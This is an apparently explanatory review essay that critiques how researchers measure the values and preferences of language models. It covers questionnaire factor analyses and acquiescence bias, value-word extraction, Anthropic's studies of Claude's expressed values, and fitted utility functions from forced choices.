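The Pinocchio data show the same problem, however. Plisiecki and colleagues had argued against acquiescence as an explanation, because high-scoring models stood out mainly on the items whose variance fell when models simulated humans. In the follow-up, they rotated the two main components into dimension A (distress, loss of control and flaws) and dimension B (warmth, absorption and meaning). Scores on A correlated at 0.89 with a measure of acquiescence. Among the items that clearly belonged to A, agreement raised the score on 226 and lowered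 it on only 14, so a model that agreed with everything would score very high.

One of the 45 questionnaires, Gavagai, is a control with eight items about a made-up word. Its first factor accounted for 28% of the variance in the models' answers, about the same as the first factor of a questionnaire on emotion regulation (29%) or one on belief in conspiracies (28%). Some models may have guessed a meaning for the word, but a factor this large can evidently appear without a real attitude behind it.

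Plisiecki and colleagues then built a new questionnaire with 24 items for each dimension, four of them reversed. Four are too few to cancel acquiescence bias, because flipping the scores of the reversed items also flips the sign of their bias, and the average still contains (20 − 4)/24, or two-thirds, of it. They therefore estimated acquiescence separately, from pairs of opposites such as "nervous" and "calm", and adjusted for it. Among 183 open models, this reduced the correlation between A and B from 0.36 to 0.03. The models seem to differ in two ways besides acquiescence, although an estimate from four items cannot remove all of the bias.

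The answers are also stable, with scores on the same items correlating at 0.93 over eight months. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) likewise found profiles that differ between models and persist when the questionnaires are repeated. This stability shows that the answers are not pure noise, but they could still reflect response style, since Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias is also stable, at least within one type of questionnaire.

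### Giving answers that look good

Unlike acquiescence, social desirability makes a respondent agree with flattering items and reject unflattering ones, so reversed items do not expose it. In Meyer and colleagues' equations, it counts as part of the trait.

Models' tendency to give desirable answers depends on how the questionnaire is presented. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave a 100-item Big Five test to GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and older models, and varied the number of items in each prompt. As the number rose from 1 to 20, GPT-4's neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 out of 5 and its scores on the other four traits rose. The average shift was 1.2 times the standard deviation of people's scores. Given five items, the three newer models recognised a personality test more than 90% of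 the time. Reversing all the items roughly halved the effect, so acquiescence can't explain all of it.

The Pinocchio study may still be subject to this effect, even though it asked one item at a time. Its neutral prompt began by saying that the model was completing a psychometric questionnaire, and Salecha and colleagues found that simply telling GPT-4 it was taking a personality test shifted its answers about as much as showing it five items at once.

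Later work mostly supports the finding. O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, had four models from 2024 answer health questionnaires as a random member of the public. On an anxiety scale, they averaged 13.0 to 15.8 out of 21 when asked one item at a time, and 7.6 to 10.1 when all the items were in one prompt. Answers became more desirable in 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, but GPT-4o mini reported more drinking. O'Malley notes that a longer prompt could change answers for other reasons, such as by making the model write in a more clinical register. Salecha and colleagues' result with an explicit label is harder to explain that way, because it appeared even with a single item.

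*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models played 50 characters and were told to answer either honestly or in the way that would make the best impression. On rating scales, the second instruction produced a significant shift towards desirable answers in all 45 combinations of model and trait. When the models had to compare two equally desirable statements, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant. The experiment shows that ratings shift easily when models are told to make a good impression, but not whether models do this unprompted.

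Acquiescence and social desirability together could produce much of the Pinocchio dimension. Suppose some models agree with nearly everything and others agree only with flattering items. Both groups will agree that they are compassionate, but they will differ on whether their emotions overwhelm them. The undesirable items will then separate the models best, as the human ratings showed.

### Values or ways of answering

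The strongest evidence that the dimension concerns how models answer comes from comparing their answers for themselves with their answers when simulating a person. In the follow-up, the quarter of models with the lowest scores on A endorsed distress items at 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1 when answering for themselves, and at 0.47 when simulating a person. The quarter with the highest scores hardly changed, from 0.54 to 0.58. The low-scoring models can produce the same claims but don't make them about themselves.

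Training appears to set much of this. Plisiecki and colleagues compared 67 models before and after post-training. Scores on B rose in 62 of them, by 0.20 on average, while A rose in some and fell in others. The question format also changed, because models can't follow a chat format before post-training. So post-training can move answers about warmth, meaning and inner speech together, as one would expect if it shifted a few general tendencies instead of setting each answer separately. But the changes in A and B were almost uncorrelated after adjustment for acquiescence. Both A and B also concern how a model describes itself, which can be a poor guide to how it behaves. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) used a questionnaire written for language models and found that their self-descriptions correlated at only 0.09 on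 average with people's ratings of their behaviour.

There is little sign that the dimension concerns values in particular. Plisiecki and colleagues classed only 11 of the 45 questionnaires as measures of values and attitudes, and one of those measures self-talk. Human ratings of how far each item expressed a belief or judgement about the world had almost no relation to the component (0.036). A model's position also depends on the prompt. Model rankings under the neutral and analogue prompts correlated only moderately (0.48) on a related score that weights items by how much their variance fell under human simulation.

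The Pinocchio dimension therefore mostly reflects how readily a model agrees with questionnaire items and how far it attributes feelings and faults to itself. These tendencies may matter to developers and users, but the 47.1% does not estimate how much of the variation in models' values lies along a single dimension. A better estimate would require analyzing the values items alone, with enough reversed items to separate a model's tendency to agree from the values it expresses.

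## Factors drawn from what models write

A questionnaire can only measure the values it includes. A list made for people may leave out values that matter in an assistant's work, such as explaining its reasoning, and include others that hardly apply, such as enjoying life's pleasures. Some researchers therefore have models write freely, then build the list of values from the text. This also removes the rating scale, so a model's tendency to agree with every item can't distort the results.

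The approach comes from personality psychology. According to the lexical hypothesis, people develop words for the differences between people that matter to them, so a dictionary is a good place to look for traits. Psychologists collect the words, remove synonyms, ask people to rate themselves or others on the remaining words, and look for factors in the ratings.

### Asking models for value words

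Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human Norms*, adapted this method to language models under the name ValueLex. They gave more than 30 models prompts such as "If my responses are based on certain values, the terms are as follows". By varying the sampling settings, such as temperature, they turned these models into 525 respondents. The answers contained 43,884 words, which they reduced to 197 distinct value terms. A factor analysis grouped terms that tended to occur together, a second step grouped them by similarity of meaning, and GPT-4 named the groups. The result was three dimensions:

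- competence, which covers the model's own abilities (accuracy, knowledge) and its usefulness (helpful, informative);
- character, which covers social qualities (friendliness, empathy) and ideals (altruism, freedom);
- integrity, which covers professional conduct (confidentiality, explainability) and ethics (justice, lack of bias).

Results differed for models without post-training. From 183 such respondents, Biedma and colleagues collected only 11,652 words but 564 distinct terms. These terms fell into four groups resembling the ends of Schwartz's two dimensions. One Llama model without post-training listed family, happiness, money and faith among its values, while the fine-tuned model Tulu 2 listed confidentiality, competence, integrity, objectivity and respect. Post-training seems to replace a broad human vocabulary with a narrow professional one. But a model without post-training just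 continues a text, so its list may only reflect the kinds of lists people have written.

*Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025) adopted the three dimensions as one of its systems for evaluating models. Ye and colleagues, however, found no terms in the ValueLex word list close to achievement, self-direction or hedonism, although models express all three when they give advice. They also objected that two words can appear in the same list without the values being linked. A model may write "fairness" after "transparency" because the two words often appear together in company mission statements. A higher temperature also does little to change which values a model favours, so the 525 respondents were less varied than one would expect from so many.

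### From free text to five factors

Ye and colleagues' own method, the Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach, infers values from advice instead of asking models to list them. It has five steps:

1. **Extracting statements.** They gathered text that models had written for earlier research projects. A language model cut it into 46,115 short value-laden statements, such as "Preference for a creative job over a highly structured one".
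2. **Naming the values.** A second model, Kaleido, named the values behind each statement. Together with the ValueLex words, this gave 127,407 mentions of 1,183 different values.
3. **Filtering.** Where two names overlapped heavily in wording or meaning, the researchers kept the more frequent one. This left 123 values.
4. **Scoring.** They had a language model write one question for each value, in the voice of a user seeking advice on a dilemma. All 693 subjects (33 models, each under 21 prompts) answered all 123 questions. A scoring model then rated how far the statements in the answers supported or opposed each value, on a scale from −1 to 1.
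5. **Extracting factors.** They ran a principal component analysis on the resulting table of 693 rows and 123 columns.

| Factor | Values with high loadings | Values in the factor | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | equity, empathy, teamwork | 43 | 0.96 |
| Risk-taking | challenge, boldness, adventure | 24 | 0.92 |
| Rule-following | realism, order, responsibility | 15 | 0.84 |
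| Self-competence | confidence, impact, proactivity | 6 | 0.76 |
| Rationality | objectivity, reliance on evidence, logic | 4 | 0.72 |

To decide how many components to keep, Ye and colleagues plotted the variance of each component in descending order and looked for the "elbow" where the curve flattens. They placed it at the fifth or sixth component and kept five because those were reliable, with alphas above 0.7. But alpha rises with the number of items. An average correlation of 0.34 among the 43 values of social responsibility is enough to produce an alpha of 0.96.

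They also removed values that did not load clearly on one factor or that lowered its reliability. The five factors contain 92 of the 123 values. Removing such values is normal when building a questionnaire, but it is a problem when counting degrees of freedom, because a value that varied independently of all five factors would load on none of them and this step would remove it.

Ye and colleagues do not report how much variance the five factors explain, but the squares of the published loadings give a rough idea. On average, a factor explains about 42% of the variance of each of its values, ranging from 48% for social responsibility to 25% for self-competence. Even for values that fit the system, the value's own factor typically leaves more than half of the variance unexplained, although the other four factors may explain some of it.

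### Fit and comparison with Schwartz's values

To test the structure, Ye and colleagues derived the factors from half of the data and ran a confirmatory factor analysis on the other half. For comparison, they used similarity of meaning to assign the same detailed values to Schwartz's ten values and to the four broader groups at the ends of his two dimensions.

| System | CFI (higher is better) | RMSEA (lower is better) |
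|---|---|---|
| Five factors | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Schwartz's four groups | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Schwartz's ten values | 0.23 | 0.11 |

The five factors have the best CFI and the worst RMSEA, and none of the systems comes near the conventional thresholds of 0.95 for CFI and 0.06 for RMSEA. The comparison also favours the five factors, because the researchers fitted them to the same kind of data and had dropped values that didn't fit the factors. Schwartz's groups had to cover values such as punctuality and accessibility, which he never set out to classify. Both halves of the data came from the same 33 models and 21 prompts, so the test cannot show that the factors would fit new models.

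A simple classifier predicting which of two models is safer was also right more often with the five factors (87%) than with Schwartz's four groups (81%) or his ten values (74%). The margins of error were between 9 and 16 percentage points, so the advantage is uncertain. Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality counted towards safety, and risk-taking and self-competence counted against it. The factors may therefore be a useful summary of how models differ, even if they don't capture every difference.

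### What the prompts and the scoring model contribute

One of the 21 prompts was the standard "You are a helpful assistant". The other 20 were value anchors, such as an instruction to answer as an assistant that desires "having an exciting life", so 660 of the 693 subjects were models instructed to favour a particular value. Nineteen of the 20 values came from Schwartz's theory, in the version that Rozen and colleagues used, and the other was animal welfare.

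These prompts probably created much of the variation that the analysis summarised. Risk-taking correlates at 0.60 with Schwartz's self-direction and 0.58 with stimulation, but at −0.78 with security and −0.72 with conformity. This contrast is one of the two dimensions of Schwartz's circle. Some prompts asked for excitement and independence and others for safety and obedience, so any group of models that follows instructions would show such a factor. Ye and colleagues also found that the five factors form a rough circle, with compatible ones close together. But value anchors can produce a circle by themselves, as the sine-like curves in Rozen and colleagues' data showed.

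Rationality is the factor least likely to have come from the prompts. None of the prompts asked for logic or objectivity, and the factor's highest correlation with any of Schwartz's values is 0.47. Ye and colleagues take this as a difference between models and people. But Rationality is also their smallest and least reliable factor.

Using only the 33 models under the standard prompt would give a cleaner estimate of how models differ, but 33 rows are very few for 123 values. Ye and colleagues used the standard prompt to check the stability of their scores. They measured 17 models with two sets of questions, one of them meant to provoke harmful answers. The correlation between each model's two profiles averaged 0.87, and the lowest was 0.19, for an early Mistral model. This is good evidence that most models have a stable profile on the five factors, but it doesn't test whether the same five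 factors would emerge without steering.

The scoring model may also add structure. It rated the same answers for every value, and the list still contained closely related values such as equity and equality. If the scorer counts support for one as support for the other, the two will correlate whatever the tested models are like. Some of the correlation would then come from the meanings of the words and some from the tested models, and a principal component analysis cannot separate the two. The scorer's agreement with psychologists, about 90%, does not rule this out, because psychologists also see equity and equality as related.

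### 3,307 values in real conversations

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, studied 700,000 conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude models during one week in February 2025, whereas the questions in Ye and colleagues' study only imitated those of real users. Huang and colleagues kept the 308,210 conversations in which the response required judgement rather than mainly facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then labelled the values in each response, defined as any considerations of what is good or important that appeared to guide it. For example, if a user complains that their job doesn't suit them and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". Human reviewers judged the labels accurate in 98.8% of the cases they checked.

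The result was 3,307 different values. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations and professionalism in 22.9%, while three-quarters of the values each made up less than 0.04% of occurrences. Other researchers have since used the values to build tests of trade-offs.

The 3,307 labels include personal autonomy, team autonomy, patient autonomy and learner autonomy, which may be one value in four settings, so the number of labels is not an estimate of degrees of freedom. Huang and colleagues sorted the labels into 266 groups, then 26, then five (practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal). These five groups are not factors either, because the labels were sorted by meaning and not by how they varied together.

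Much of the variation came from the users. Claude emphasized "healthy boundaries" when giving relationship advice and "historical accuracy" when asked about disputed historical events. It also often expressed the same value as the user, such as "authenticity", and opposed other values, for example by responding to "deception" with "honesty". A factor analysis of these labels would therefore largely reflect what people talk to Claude about.

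### Four axes and 15% of the variation

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, tried to remove this influence. The researchers first grouped the 3,307 values by hand into 339. They then sampled 309,815 conversations with subjective tasks, spread evenly over three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and 20 languages. For each conversation, Claude recorded which of the 339 values were present, along with the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

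The analysis controlled for these last three. The usual method is to predict each label from the controls and analyse only the difference between the label and the prediction. Suppose Claude shows warmth in 60% of conversations in which people seek comfort and in 10% of those about business plans (the numbers are invented). A warm reply then counts as 0.4 above expectation in the first case and 0.9 in the second. The remaining variation is in how Claude responds to the same kind of request. However, the controls also remove the typical way Claude adapts its values to a situation, which is arguably part of its values too.

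Anthropic then reduced the 339 values to four axes:

| Axis | Values at one end | Values at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. caution | accommodation, respect for preferences | responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth vs. rigor | encouragement, positive framing | accuracy, transparency |
| Depth vs. brevity | nuance, critical thinking | brevity, compliance |
| Candor vs. execution | honesty, intellectual humility | results orientation, optimization |

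Some factors have opposite ends, but others have ends that can appear together. According to The Decoder's news report on the study, *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* (2026), more deference went with less caution and more warmth with less rigor, but depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candor and execution.

Together, the four axes capture 15% of the variation. The Decoder specifies that this is a share of the variation left after the controls, so the axes account for less than 15% of all the variation in Claude's expressed values unless they also explain some of what the controls removed. If the 339 labels were unrelated and equally variable, any four axes would capture only about 1.2% (4/339). The labels therefore do vary together, but most of their variation lies outside the four axes.

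The three models differ little on average. The two largest departures from the overall mean are Opus 4.7's leans towards caution (0.24 standard deviations) and depth (0.23). Sonnet 4.6 leans 0.14 towards deference and 0.17 towards warmth. The models differ most on the axis from deference to caution, but even there, these averages imply that the choice of model accounts for only about 3% of the variance between conversations. If positions on the axis are normally distributed, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models did not differ.

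The differences match people's impressions of the models. Users have remarked that Opus 4.7 hedges more, and Anthropic described Sonnet 4.6 as warm when releasing it, though The Decoder points out that a company's own description is not an independent check. The labelling is not fully independent either, because Sonnet 4.6 did it and was also one of the three models studied. Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested 800 conversations in translation, but could not rule out some remaining bias between languages.

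### Why one system looks compact and the other does not

| | Ye and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Rows in the data | 693 combinations of model and prompt | 309,815 conversations |
| Models | 33 | 3 |
| Questions | the same 123 for every subject | different in each conversation |
| Largest known influence | steering prompts, left in | task, topic and user's values, controlled for |
| Score for a value | −1 to 1, combined over many answers | present or absent in one conversation |
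| Outcome | five factors | four axes with 15% of the remaining variation |

The first design adds variation that many values share, because prompting a model for safety also changes its scores for stability, comfort and adventure. The second removes such variation, because a shared task or topic is one of the main reasons several values appear in the same conversation. The two designs would therefore give different results even on the same model.

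Averaging widens the gap because it reduces random variation. Suppose a subject's steady tendency accounts for 15% of the variance in single answers, and the other 85% varies at random from one answer to the next. In an average over 123 answers, the random part shrinks from 85 to 85/123, or about 0.7, so the tendency accounts for 15/15.7, or 96%, of the variance. Ye and colleagues' scores and the summary scores behind the questionnaire study's 47.1% component both combine many answers, whereas each of Anthropic's labels describes a single conversation.

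Labeling values only as present or absent also weakens correlations. If two normally distributed tendencies correlate at 0.5 and each produces a label in half of the conversations, the labels correlate at 0.33. If each produces a label in a tenth of the conversations, they correlate at 0.25. Judging by Huang and colleagues' frequencies, most values appear in far fewer than a tenth of conversations.

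Random labelling errors reduce the share further, as noise did in the fifty models' single questionnaire answers. If half of the variance in the labels were noise, the four axes would account for 30% of the rest. Other errors can raise the share. A labeller that marks "encouragement" whenever it marks "warmth" makes the two labels correlate, even if some responses show only warmth. The 85% of variance outside the four axes is therefore partly noise and is not a count of further independent values.

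Neither design is well suited to counting the dimensions along which trained models differ. Ye and colleagues had 33 models but mixed differences between models with differences between prompts. Anthropic had only three models, whose average profiles can differ along at most two dimensions because three points always lie in a plane. The four axes therefore mainly describe how responses vary between conversations.

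Anthropic's comparison of languages suggests that the axes can shift separately. Claude's average position varied most between languages on warmth vs. rigor and on candor vs. execution, with the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigor in English and Russian. The other two axes varied least across languages, but they are the ones on which Opus 4.7 differs most from the other models. If a single tendency moved all four axes, changing the language and changing the model should shift them in the same proportions.

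## Forced choices and fitted utility functions

Mazeika and colleagues made language models choose between outcomes as different as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact. They then tested how well a single ranking could account for each model's choices.

### From choices to utilities

The list has 500 briefly described outcomes, including gifts, sums of money, news events, chores for the model and changes in the legal status of AIs. The 23 models (18 open-source and 5 proprietary) range from small Llama and Qwen models to GPT-4o. Each prompt presents two outcomes, labelled A and B, as observations about the state of the world and asks which implied state the model would prefer.

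Asking about every pair would be expensive, so a program chooses the pairs in rounds:

1. It starts with random pairs in which each outcome meets two others.
2. The model answers each pair 20 times, ten times with each outcome listed first. The share of answers for an outcome is its observed choice probability.
3. The program fits the Thurstonian model. It adjusts the mean and variance of every outcome until the predicted probabilities come as close as possible to the observed ones.
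4. It picks up to 500 new pairs, favouring outcomes that have close means and few earlier comparisons, and repeats steps 2 and 3.
5. It stops after about 2N log₂ N pairs, where N is the number of outcomes. For 500 outcomes that makes 8,965 pairs, or 179,300 answers per model.

Mazeika and colleagues then check the fitted utilities against random pairs that the program left out of the fit.

Suppose the fit gives the fall in poverty a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and the kayak a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.8 (the numbers are invented). The predicted probability of choosing the fall in poverty is

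Φ( (0.9 − 0.1) / √(0.6² + 0.8²) ) = Φ(0.8/1) = 0.79,

or about 16 answers out of 20. If both standard deviations were half as large, the same difference in means would give Φ(1.6), or 95%. The formula adds the two variances because Mazeika and colleagues assume that the utilities of different outcomes vary independently. That is a simplification. If a model valued everything charitable more highly on some runs than on others, its choices between two charitable outcomes would be steadier than the formula predicts.

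Listing each outcome first half of the time matters because models often favour a letter when they have no clear preference between the outcomes. GPT-4o answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever came first. It always took the money when the amount was $10,000 and always took the car when the amount was $1,000, so its answers did depend on the options. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as indifference. Across many models, this averaging made held-out choices easier to predict. However, a weak model that answered "A" to everything would also be counted as indifferent, even if it had no preferences at all.

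### How well one ranking fits

For comparison, Mazeika and colleagues ran the same procedure on a simulated chooser that tosses a coin for every answer.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Coin |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs whose majority choice the utilities predict | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Average share of answers for the more popular outcome | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Logarithm of the probability of a preference cycle | −1.61 | −0.484 |

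The coin scores above 50% on the second measure because 20 tosses rarely split evenly. On average, the more common side gets 58.8% of them.

The last row gives the logarithm of the share of triads (sets of three outcomes) with circular preferences, called cycles. The axis of the corresponding chart shows that the logarithms are base 10, so GPT-4o's choices are cyclic in 10^−1.61, or 2.5%, of triads, and the coin's in 33%. Natural logarithms would give 20% and 62%. Random choices should make only a quarter of triads cyclic, because the three choices in a triad can go 2³ = 8 ways and two of those are cycles. Ties may explain the coin's higher rate, since 20 tosses split 10–10 for 18% of pairs, and counting a tie as a preference in both directions would add cycles. GPT-4o's rate is far below both 25% and 33%. Mazeika and colleagues report rates below 1% for the largest models, though GPT-4o's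 is higher.

Coherence also rises with capability. Across models, the accuracy of the fitted utilities correlates at 0.756 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so MMLU scores account for about 57% of the variance in accuracy. The logarithm of the cycle probability correlates with MMLU scores at −0.787.

Later studies partly confirm the trend. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycles in 20 models' choices on material from Quora. Excluding models with a strong bias towards one answer position weakened the correlation to −0.60, and the rank correlation, at −0.43, was no longer statistically significant. On professional tasks from the GDPval benchmark, the same exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25. Some of the apparent growth in coherence may therefore come from weak models that pick a position instead of comparing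 the options.

The pattern extends beyond hypothetical outcomes. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes an experiment by Ren and colleagues that placed two conversations in a model's context, as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which had made it happier. A Thurstonian model fitted the answers of many of the 56 models reasonably well, and more capable models were more coherent.

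### Choices between lotteries

A ranking of certain outcomes doesn't determine how a model will choose between gambles. For that, economists use the expected utility property, which holds if the utility of a lottery equals the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

U(L) = Σ pᵢ U(oᵢ)

If $100 has a utility of 0.5 and $0 has a utility of −0.7, a lottery with a 50% chance of each should have a utility of −0.1. Mazeika and colleagues estimated the utilities of such lotteries from the models' choices and compared them with the weighted averages. The average gap was smaller in models with higher MMLU scores (correlation −0.874). They also tested events whose probabilities the model had to judge for itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 should be an average over the possible candidates. For these events, the correlation was −0.676.

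Expected utility is a more demanding test than transitivity because it depends on the distances between utilities as well as their order. In the Thurstonian fit, those distances come from how reliably the model chooses between outcomes that are certain, and a lottery's fitted utility need not equal the weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. Still, a chooser that merely placed every lottery somewhere between its best and worst outcomes would have a fairly small gap between the two. Mazeika and colleagues report no comparison with such a rule, so the trend better supports the claim that larger models come closer to expected utility than the claim that they calculate it.

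### What coherence compresses

With 500 outcomes there are 500 × 499/2 = 124,750 pairs. If every choice could go either way regardless of the others, describing a model's preferences would take 124,750 yes-or-no facts. A transitive chooser needs far fewer. There are 500! possible rankings, and picking out one of them takes log₂(500!), or about 3,770, yes-or-no facts. Transitivity therefore removes 97% of the freedom in the choices. The Thurstonian model, which also predicts how firm each preference is, has 1,000 parameters: a mean and a variance for each outcome. (Strictly, 998 of them matter, because the zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary.)

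That is a large reduction, but it stops at one utility per outcome. Any of the 500! rankings would fit equally well, including one that put kayaks above the end of poverty. Reducing the utilities to a few factors would take a further equation, such as

U(o) = w₁f₁(o) + w₂f₂(o) + … + wₖfₖ(o),

where the f's are features of the outcome, such as the money gained or the lives saved, and the w's are the weights a model gives them. If five features predicted all 500 utilities, five weights would describe the model's preferences over the whole list. Nothing in the fit of Mazeika and colleagues tests for this. They did run a principal component analysis on utilities for US policies, but it compares models and simulated politicians with one another. The 92% is therefore compatible with one degree of freedom and with nearly 500.

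### Why beating a coin is a low bar

A chooser that uses a single crude cue can do as well as GPT-4o on all three measures. Suppose it sorts the 500 outcomes into six roughly equal levels by how pleasant they sound. It always picks the outcome from the higher level, and picks at random when both are from the same level. The fitted utilities would correctly predict its choices for the roughly 83.5% of pairs that span two levels and, by chance, for half of the remaining 16.5%, giving an accuracy of 92%. The more popular outcome in each pair would receive 93% of the answers on average. Cycles could occur only among three outcomes from the same level, and 0.7% of all triads would be cyclic.

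GPT-4o probably doesn't work this way, but a comparison with coin tosses can't rule it out, because coin tosses don't depend on what the outcomes are. The robustness checks don't rule it out either. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed similar across seven languages, several wordings of the question, different labels for the options and long software logs placed before the question. These checks show that the ranking doesn't depend on the form of the prompt. But a model that chose the more pleasant-sounding outcome would also pass them, since an outcome that sounds pleasant in English also sounds pleasant in French.

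Two replications of the method suggest that the coherence of models' choices depends on the cues available. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) included outcomes that save different numbers of people or animals. Within each group, such as one religion or species, the number saved and the fitted utility had an average rank correlation of 0.9998, which a model can achieve just by comparing two numbers. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) used 100 ladders of seven graded outcomes. Preferences generally rose along the ladders, but a strict measure of whether they rose at every step averaged 59.5%, where a fully coherent chooser would score close to 100%. This is roughly what one would expect if models distinguish good outcomes from bad ones more reliably than they distinguish neighbouring grades.

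A direct test would be to have people, or an unrelated model, rate how pleasant each of the 500 outcomes sounds, and then to predict the choices from those ratings alone. If the ratings predicted nearly 92% of held-out choices, one dimension would account for most of what the utilities capture. Mazeika and colleagues did not run this test.

The nearest tests are indirect. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), ten models reported how they felt about monetary outcomes and also made choices involving gambles. In one study, Kimi K2.5's reported feelings predicted its choices better than utility models fitted to pooled data, but not better than utility models fitted individually. The advantage over the pooled models was not significant in a second study. GPT-5 nano's reported feelings did not outperform even the pooled models. So there is no robust evidence that reported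 feelings add anything to monetary utility in predicting choices. But larger sums presumably also sound more pleasant, so pleasantness could still be the cue behind both the reported feelings and the choices.

Ren and colleagues also had models rate how happy each conversation made them, from 1 to 7. According to Williams, these ratings correlated with the models' pairwise comparisons at 0.47 on average across 42 models, and the correlation was higher in more capable models. A correlation of 0.47 corresponds to 22% of the variance, so factors other than reported happiness could explain much of the rest, although noise in the ratings would also lower the correlation. The comparison question asked about happiness, so the experiment can't show whether pleasantness drives choices when the question doesn't mention happiness. Williams argues that existing experiments do not adequately separate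 pleasant or unpleasant states from preferences, value judgements and role-play.

### Teaching scenarios and films

Researchers have since applied the method to narrower subjects, where the available cues are easier to see. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) worked with a panel of 23 experts on 48 principles for AI in teaching and wrote three scenarios for each principle, one following it, one neutral and one contradicting it. GPT-5.1 compared all 10,296 pairs of scenarios ten times each. Its choices were transitive in 99.78% of sampled triads, and the fitted utilities matched 92.79% of its choices.

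Much of this fit could come from recognising the three kinds of scenario. A chooser that ranked every scenario following a principle above every neutral one, and every neutral one above every contradictory one, would reach about 84% accuracy and 97% transitivity even if it tossed a coin within each kind. GPT-5.1 beats that chooser on both measures, so it also distinguishes between principles. Autenrieth included the variants partly to prevent socially desirable answers, but a scenario written to contradict good practice can make the desirable answer easier to spot. (Some of the contradictory scenarios are respectable teaching, such as explaining a rule fully before the exercises.)

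The content of the ranking is more informative than its coherence. GPT-5.1 mostly agreed with the experts where they agreed among themselves, and it took definite positions where they disagreed. For example, it gave priority to emotional responsiveness, although only 5.9% of the experts in the final round wanted an AI to provide emotional support directly. The eight areas that group the principles came from the experts' discussions, so they are not factors found in the model's choices.

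Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, try to explain fitted scores with a few features. Eight models each made 20,000 choices between pairs from a list of 200 films: 80 with critical acclaim, 80 with commercial success and 40 with both. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model and then predicted each film's score from its group, its era, its IMDb user rating and its number of IMDb votes (a measure of how well known it is).

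All eight models favoured acclaimed but little-known films over commercial hits without acclaim, and the larger model in each family did so more strongly. GPT-5.4 chose the acclaimed film 87.8% of the time and GPT-5.4 Nano 70.3%. Acclaim, visibility and user ratings each helped to explain the scores and together predicted a good part of the pattern, but none was enough alone. Films with both acclaim and commercial success scored higher than films with acclaim alone. Adjusting for how well known the films were reversed this order, and adjusting for user ratings as well removed much of the disadvantage of the commercial hits.

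The wording of the question also affects the ranking. When Jee and Shaw asked which film the model would recommend to a general audience, the ranking differed from the one they got by asking which film it preferred. A model can have a coherent ranking for each question without having one ranking that covers both.

### Preferences after further training

Coherence can also serve as a check for damage from training. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, studied fine-tuning on synthetic documents, in which researchers invent articles and reports in order to give a model a new belief or habit. They gave models quirks such as a concern for animal welfare or a tendency to promote themselves, and then elicited preferences over 500 fixed items. Their measure, decisiveness, is the average of |2P − 1| over all pairs, where P is the fitted probability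 of choosing one item over the other. It is easier to read as the average probability of choosing the preferred item:

| Model | Before | Documents applied to the post-trained model | Documents applied to the base model, change then transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83% | 67% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 71% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 84% | 78% | 82% |

The figures for Qwen and Llama are averages over four quirks, and those for DeepSeek cover only animal welfare. For the last column, Nutter and colleagues trained the model as it was before post-training and added the resulting weight changes to the finished assistant. This did less damage in all three models. They repeated the comparison at successive stages of OLMo 3's training and again found that only changes learned before post-training preserved its preferences.

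Training on one narrow subject thus weakened preferences across a list of 500 items. This doesn't show that the model's values are tied together, because preferences can weaken overall without a change of values. Halving every difference in utility, for example, would lower decisiveness without changing the ranking. Decisiveness also can't distinguish indifference from inconsistency, because the fitted probabilities always agree with a single ranking. Contradictory choices pull the fitted utilities closer together, just as indifference does.

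Separate evidence suggests that contradiction is part of the problem. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked models the same questions repeatedly and estimated how many different positions they took. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged 1.06 positions per question. Narrowly fine-tuned models varied more, equivalent to 1.1 to 2.3 times as many positions. Two of the least consistent had also lost 16 and 20 points on a school mathematics test, so their contradictions may reflect general damage.

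### Newer models and gambles

The most recent work suggests that some consistency comes from arithmetic. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) gave models a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The sure amount at which a model switches is its certainty equivalent. A risk-neutral model, which cares only about the expected number of tokens, gambles at 9 and takes the sure amount above 10, so its certainty equivalent is estimated at about 9.5. Newer full-size GPT models came closer to this value: 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Their answers also depended less on the question's format.

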